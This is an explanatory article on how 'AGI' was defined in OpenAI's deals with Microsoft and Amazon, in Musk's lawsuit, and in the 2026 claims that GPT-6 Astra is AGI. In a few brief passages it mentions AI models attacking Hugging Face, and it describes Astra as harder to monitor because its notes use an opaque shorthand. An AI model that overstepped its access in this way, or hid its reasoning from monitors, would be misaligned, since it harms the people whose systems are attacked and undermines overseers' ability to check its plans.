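AGI may still be a condition in another contract, Amazon's February 2026 agreement to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The Information reported that $35 billion of this depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. Amazon's announcement confirmed that $15 billion would come first and the rest later, under "certain conditions" that it did not specify.

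If the report is right, declaring AGI would bring OpenAI money from Amazon. Earlier, it would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. Either way, OpenAI would have a reason to declare early. But a share sale would also meet Amazon's condition and would be much easier to verify, so the definition of AGI would matter only if OpenAI wanted the money before it could sell its shares.

### How other contracts handle uncertain events

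Contracts often depend on events that neither side can predict, and the people who draft them have learned to choose triggers that a third party can check. Investors in catastrophe bonds, for example, earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Some of these bonds base the payout on an insurer's actual losses, which people may argue about for years. Others use a physical measurement, such as the air pressure at the centre of a hurricane.

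The $100 billion test had a lot of what insurers call basis risk, the gap between a contract's trigger and the real loss, because profit is only loosely connected to intelligence. Jamaica faced the same problem with a $150 million bond whose payout depended on air pressure. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage there in July 2024, but the pressure wasn't low enough and Jamaica got nothing. The far stronger Hurricane Melissa met the condition in October 2025, and Jamaica received the full amount. The $100 billion test was also harder for an outsider to check, because the ability to make a profit can't simply be measured like air pressure.

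Drug companies often make payments depend on a regulator's decision. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another $9 a share if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three drugs by certain dates. The FDA approved one of them 36 days after its deadline, so the shareholders lost a payment worth about $6.4 billion. Investors sued, claiming the company had deliberately moved slowly.

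The expert panel of October 2025 resembled the drug deal more than the bond. It was meant to be independent of both companies, as the FDA is, but the FDA has published standards, and drug companies know what kind of trials it expects. The panel had no published standard. OpenAI would also have controlled the timing, because the panel had to wait for it to declare AGI. Critics said Bristol Myers Squibb had similar control in the drug deal.

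A better trigger would have named a set of tests, a success rate and an organisation to run them. Even that might not have lasted, because AI systems have often passed tests without acquiring the broader abilities those tests were meant to measure.

### How the contract affected research

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-step scale of progress. The Decoder lists the steps:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
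2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person does.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can make new inventions.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an entire organisation.

Managers told employees that OpenAI was close to the second step, which meant systems that could solve problems as well as someone with a PhD working without tools. The Decoder matched the Charter's definition of AGI to the fifth step. Fortune (2024) was less sure. It asked whether a system that helped to invent a cure for cancer might count as AGI at the fourth, and was also unsure where superintelligence belonged. The scale was therefore little help in deciding when the AGI clause would apply.

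OpenAI's five levels didn't measure danger. A chatbot that could explain how to make a biological weapon would be at the first level, two below an agent that could only book restaurants. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) noted that neither OpenAI's levels nor Google DeepMind's referred to AI systems becoming autonomous, although DeepMind had a separate scale for that.

OpenAI's researchers wrote a longer paper on the idea, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which OpenAI never published. According to Wired's June 2025 report, the paper described a spectrum of increasingly general and capable systems instead of giving a single definition of AGI. Wired's sources gave different reasons for not releasing it. One recalled that people inside OpenAI had mentioned the Microsoft agreement as an obstacle. Another thought the paper hadn't met the company's technical standards.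 An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had held the ideas back to protect its relationship with Microsoft.

Lawyers might have worried about how Microsoft would respond if OpenAI published a scale and rated its best model on it. If OpenAI put the model at the second of five steps, Microsoft could cite this against any declaration of AGI in the next year or two. If OpenAI put it much higher, Microsoft might suspect that a declaration was coming. But that doesn't show that anyone acted on such a worry, and research papers often go unpublished because they aren't good enough.

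OpenAI's contract with Microsoft clearly affected how Sam Altman wrote about AGI. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he called AGI a weakly defined term and described it loosely. He added in a footnote that he didn't intend to alter or interpret "the definitions and processes that define our relationship with Microsoft", and admitted that the footnote seemed silly. Scientists can usually change their definitions freely, but Altman had to consider whether his wording might be used in a court case.

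All this concerns what OpenAI published and how it talked. There is no comparable evidence that the clause changed which safety problems its researchers worked on.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, tried to have a court decide whether AGI already existed. He sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. One part of the argument ran roughly as follows:

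1. OpenAI licensed only pre-AGI technology to Microsoft.
2. GPT-4 is AGI.
3. The licence therefore doesn't cover GPT-4.
4. OpenAI's board should have said so, but after the upheaval of November 2023 it was too close to Microsoft to do it.

For step 2, Musk relied partly on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers. They wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but "still incomplete" version of an AGI system. The claim that GPT-4 was AGI was weak under the contract's definition, because GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but couldn't work unsupervised for long, much less outperform people at most paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave it 27 percent on their scale.

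Step 4 was stronger, because a board may avoid deciding whether AGI has been reached if the decision could take a valuable right from its largest investor. Musk also had a stake in the answer, since xAI competed with both OpenAI and Microsoft.

No court ruled on any of this. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, the day before a hearing on whether it could proceed, and filed a new one in federal court that August. In a request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) counted 26 claims against it and its leaders, many of which the judge had already dismissed. In October 2025 Musk dropped his remaining contract claim but pursued others, including one that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

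OpenAI's lawyers were also loose with the definition. An April 2025 filing described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans" (OpenAI, 2025). This description left out autonomy and work, and because it didn't specify the tasks at which AGI had to outperform humans, it would include a chess program.

The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. Musk testified that he hadn't opposed a for-profit arm in the early discussions, as long as its profits were limited and it ceased to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On this account, AGI would have ended OpenAI's commercial business, a much larger consequence than one company losing its licence.

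Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that it wasn't a technical case, and The Information reports that she barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. She was surely right about the law, because the question was whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. But as a result, the most prominent trial about OpenAI's mission didn't examine the danger that the mission was supposed to address.

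On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not rule on the accusations themselves. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. The judge had suggested that he would have difficulty, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

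### Whether the clause could have protected the public

None of these definitions measured safety. A system that outperformed people at most paid work, or earned $100 billion, could be well aligned or dangerously misaligned. A system could also be dangerous without meeting either test, like the models that broke into Hugging Face. The October 2025 terms required "appropriate safety guardrails" for Microsoft's use of models built after AGI, but the published version doesn't define them or specify who would judge them.

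The clause was meant to leave AGI with a nonprofit that had a duty to humanity rather than a company with a duty to its shareholders. The original terms gave the nonprofit's board some power to do this. If the board had decided that a system was too powerful for Microsoft to sell, it could have declared it AGI and refused to hand it over.

The AGI clause restricted only Microsoft. OpenAI could have declared that a system was AGI and released it to everyone the same day. A declaration also would not have taken back the models Microsoft already had. If each model were slightly better than the last and the board declared the tenth to be AGI, Microsoft would keep the ninth, which could do almost as much.

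The board would also have needed enough power to act against its investors. In November 2023 it fired Altman without consulting Microsoft. Within about a day, according to GeekWire, Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, which Microsoft estimated would cost roughly $25 billion. Altman was back in less than a week, and Microsoft's executives had objected to some of the candidates for the new board. A declaration of AGI would have threatened Microsoft much more directly than a change of chief executive, and the directors would have had to defend it without an agreed test for AGI.

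The clause was probably most useful as a bargaining chip. In October 2025 OpenAI gave up much of its power over the declaration of AGI. Under the same agreement, it gained more freedom to work with other companies, and Microsoft supported its restructuring. The trade was commercially reasonable, but the public was not a party to it and lost whatever protection the clause had offered.

A clause meant for safety could have used OpenAI's own capability thresholds, for example by suspending Microsoft's right to a model rated Critical in cybersecurity until outside experts had approved the safeguards at both companies. Such a clause would have applied to GPT-6 Astra whether or not it was AGI.

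OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer mentions a board decision about AGI. Instead, it describes the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. The committee can halt the release of a model without first deciding whether the model is AGI. Most members of the nonprofit's board also sit on the board of the company that would sell the model, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

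## Claims that AGI has arrived, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the claim no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. People had been making similar claims since 2023, usually with weaker definitions than the one in OpenAI's Charter.

### Two claims from 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the paper that Musk later cited in his lawsuit. They had early access to GPT-4. They defined AGI as a system with broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above the human level. Because GPT-4 might have seen the answers to standard tests in training, they also made up odd tasks. In one, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 suggested laying out the eggs in three rows of three on top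 of the book.

Bubeck and colleagues wrote of "sparks" of general intelligence and called GPT-4 incomplete because it didn't fully meet their definition. They reported that it was bad at planning ahead and couldn't keep learning after training.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made a bolder claim that October in the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Their evidence, as Musser describes it, was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks this is because predicting the next word of any text requires a lot of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language gains a much broader ability. In people, language and reasoning can be separate, since some patients with brain damage lose their speech but can still do maths or play chess. He replies that language models don't separate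 the two so cleanly.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition requires breadth but hardly any skill. Morris and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that autumn when they rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level on their scale. AGI in this sense had arrived by 2023, but a system can qualify while doing most things badly, so its arrival is little evidence of how the system could affect jobs or computer networks.

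### The academic argument

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level general intelligence. They thought sceptics were holding AI to standards they would never apply to a person, such as perfection or mastery of every subject. A physicist who speaks no Mandarin and makes mistakes in arithmetic is still generally intelligent.

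This reply works well against anyone who confuses AGI with superintelligence, but less well against Hendrycks and colleagues, who compared models with a well-educated adult and gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories, something nearly every adult can do. Chen and colleagues could answer that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. But that person would struggle to hold most jobs, so the answer wouldn't show that a model meets an economic definition of AGI.

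### The statements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was less sure which model would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and thought it would be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

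When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had similarly called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before the launch. Yet Axios (2026) reports that Altman said at a preview for important customers that he expected Astra to invent new things that mattered, and called that "a very AGI-like thing". On an earlier podcast, quoted by Windows Central, he had suggested that AGI might already have gone by unnoticed and said of the term that "we never defined that", although OpenAI had defined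 it in its 2018 Charter.

On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote, without Brockman's qualifications, that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's official account had announced Astra with test scores and hadn't used the term "AGI".

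*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts two earlier occasions when Huang declared AGI. In March he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, a standard he didn't mention in September. Between those months, according to TechSpot, he told investors that the milestone was senseless. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but the claim can't be checked without a definition.

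Brockman hadn't given a definition either, so reporters supplied different ones. Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", which OpenAI had published in 2023. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's definition, which requires a system to be highly autonomous and do economically valuable work. The Next Web then attributed the 2023 wording to the Charter. The choice matters because a system that beat nearly everyone at science and mathematics but needed constant supervision might count as generally smarter than humans, though it wouldn't be highly autonomous.

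In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both definitions as vague. She argued that no definition was stable enough to judge Astra by, and concluded from this that it hadn't achieved AGI. But that seems to be a reason to withhold judgement, since an unstable definition can't show that a system falls short either.

### Astra under six definitions

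With specific definitions, some verdicts are possible:

| Definition of AGI | Evidence | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for a human | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed the Turing test | Very probably met |
| Achieving goals in any environment | Nearly perfect scores in unfamiliar games | None possible, because nobody can calculate the universal intelligence measure and it has no human threshold |
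| Doing most economically valuable work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown, and doubtful |
| Learning skills as efficiently as people | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3 | Met in these games, unknown elsewhere |
| Matching a well-educated adult's abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing long-term memories | None possible without a new score |
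| Earning about $100 billion in profit | An earlier forecast put OpenAI's first profit in 2029 | Not met, unless the ability to earn it is enough |

OpenAI adopted the economic definition as its own standard, and the evidence that Astra meets it is mixed. Franzen reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. But it failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and an employer who doesn't know which ones will have to check them all. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. Astra may need less supervision, but it has no body, so it can't do the work of a nurse or a plumber. How much that matters depends on whether "most economically valuable work" is measured in tasks, jobs or wages.

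On 10 September the AGI Society, which organizes the conference where Omohundro presented his idea of AI drives, published its own comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence. The society found no generally accepted test. It relied on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's game, and noted that several other abilities researchers have proposed measuring had not been directly tested in Astra. Some proposed tests, such as Wozniak's coffee test, require a robot.

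AGI Society also raised the question of which system should get the credit. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had then put it into a form that a computer could check. Finding the proof was an achievement of OpenAI's systems taken together, so it can't count as evidence that Astra alone is AGI. It might still count towards OpenAI having built AGI, because the Charter uses the plural "systems".

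At least one organisation, the consultancy Forrester, did judge Astra by a definition it had written beforehand. In August 2025, Forrester had defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra qualifies for the first of four stages. Setting the criteria in advance was good practice, but the first stage only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires autonomy across domains.

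### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman's most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness around the model.

Astra reasons privately before each move. ARC Prize's standard harness discards this reasoning after each move, so Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

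ARC Prize tested Astra with different amounts of reasoning. These are some of the results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in that harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In the standard harness, Astra scored lower with a little reasoning than with none, perhaps because it puts more of its thinking into its notes when it can't reason privately.

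The Provider Adapter is better for comparing Astra with humans, because the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves. With maximum reasoning in that harness, Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who finished the level. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same treatment. Many reports, including some by The Next Web, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8 percent in the standard harness. They should have used Astra's standard harness score of 62.7 percent, which is still about eight times Sol's.

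Astra is also not the only system with a nearly perfect score. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with that software and 30.16 percent without it. If such a score were enough for AGI, Opus 5 with that software would qualify too.

When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that mastering them wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it repeated this after testing Astra. Its definition of AGI covers every skill a person can learn, whereas the games cover a narrow range, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal. Someone learning to manage a restaurant, by contrast, has to cope with unreliable suppliers and decide what kind of restaurant it should be. Toby Walsh, the computer scientist who proposed the "Turing red flag" law, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for something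 general.

Astra invented a shorthand for its notes on the games, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A person who knows the game can work out what this means, but plain sentences would be easier for a monitor to check for signs of a hidden plan.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus compared Astra with a list of ten tasks from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* says that Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity. If Brundage loses, he would give $20,000. The bet favors Brundage on average only if his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent.

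Some of the tasks are things many people can do, such as following a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning a new video game within hours. Others are professional work, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Three are far harder: writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. A reader of the bet objected that these three go well beyond AGI, and Forrester makes a similar criticism. The criticism applies to the whole bet, because a system that did everything except these three tasks would score only seven, so nobody can win with AI that only matches a well-educated adult.

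Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" definition concrete. But the bet is older than that definition, and Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two of Marcus's earlier essays.

In his first reaction to Astra, quoted in a forum thread called *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. That was probably too harsh. One task is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check. Astra had just done this for a very difficult proof, though the bet requires it for arbitrary proofs. Another task involves video games, and OpenAI had reported in July that Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ended.

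### Definitions that put AGI in the future

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, now distinguishes more advanced kinds of AGI from "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the sorts of mental tasks people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that in November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, so he evidently didn't think Astra had settled whether it had arrived.

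In a 2025 podcast, Legg described how one might test for AGI. The system would first have to match typical people on a wide range of tasks. A team would then spend a month or two looking for any mental task that people can typically do and the system can't. If they found none, he would call the system AGI for practical purposes. Walsh expects Astra to fail this kind of test. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A weakness of the test is that the result depends on how hard the team looks, but it prevents a developer from choosing only the tasks its model is good at.

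Demis Hassabis, whose definition of AGI requires the full range of human mental abilities, has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would show whether a system can produce a major new theory without having read about it. But developers would have far less training text than they use today, and a system might fail for that reason. Almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed the test, so it measures the highest human ability rather than typical ability. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

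Goertzel judged Astra by a standard similar to Hassabis's. He told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

### What followed from the claim

Brockman was right that OpenAI's main contractual trigger no longer existed. His answer left out Amazon's investment, part of which may still have depended on AGI, but he was giving only a personal opinion.

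The law didn't treat Astra differently either, because neither the American nor the European process for evaluating models depends on whether a model is AGI. Constantin explains that the American government's review before release was voluntary and explicitly not an approval, and that the European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

OpenAI did change how it worked around the time of the launch, but it gave other reasons. It restricted Astra's hacking abilities because of the model's Critical cybersecurity rating. Altman, who was under scrutiny over the attack on Hugging Face, told Axios that progress on alignment and safety would now set the company's pace. According to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, OpenAI had slowed some research and delayed a major training run because of the attack.

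On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by Jakub Pachocki arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki had already signed an open letter in July asking the American government to pace AI development. Fried reports that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in OpenAI's tests, and that Pachocki wanted better ways to follow a model's reasoning. The letter and Fried's report suggest that his essay was not a response to the arrival of AGI.

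Brockman came closest to linking the AGI label with safety. In the Stratechery interview, he described the AGI era as a phase in which safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". He added that OpenAI had always believed in advancing them together with capability, so even he didn't present this as a new policy prompted by the arrival of AGI.

Investors responded to the release but did not seem to expect it to change the economy completely. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, rose 15 percent, while Nvidia's fell 2 percent. Halperin told Roytburg that interest rates are a better guide than shares. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to interest rates after inflation, so expectations of 10 percent annual growth would push those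 rates to nearly 10 percent. Rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. Investors may be wrong, as most forecasters of AI progress have been recently.

The test results had the clearest effect on research. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. Astra's results contradicted this, and ARC Prize has since been considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.
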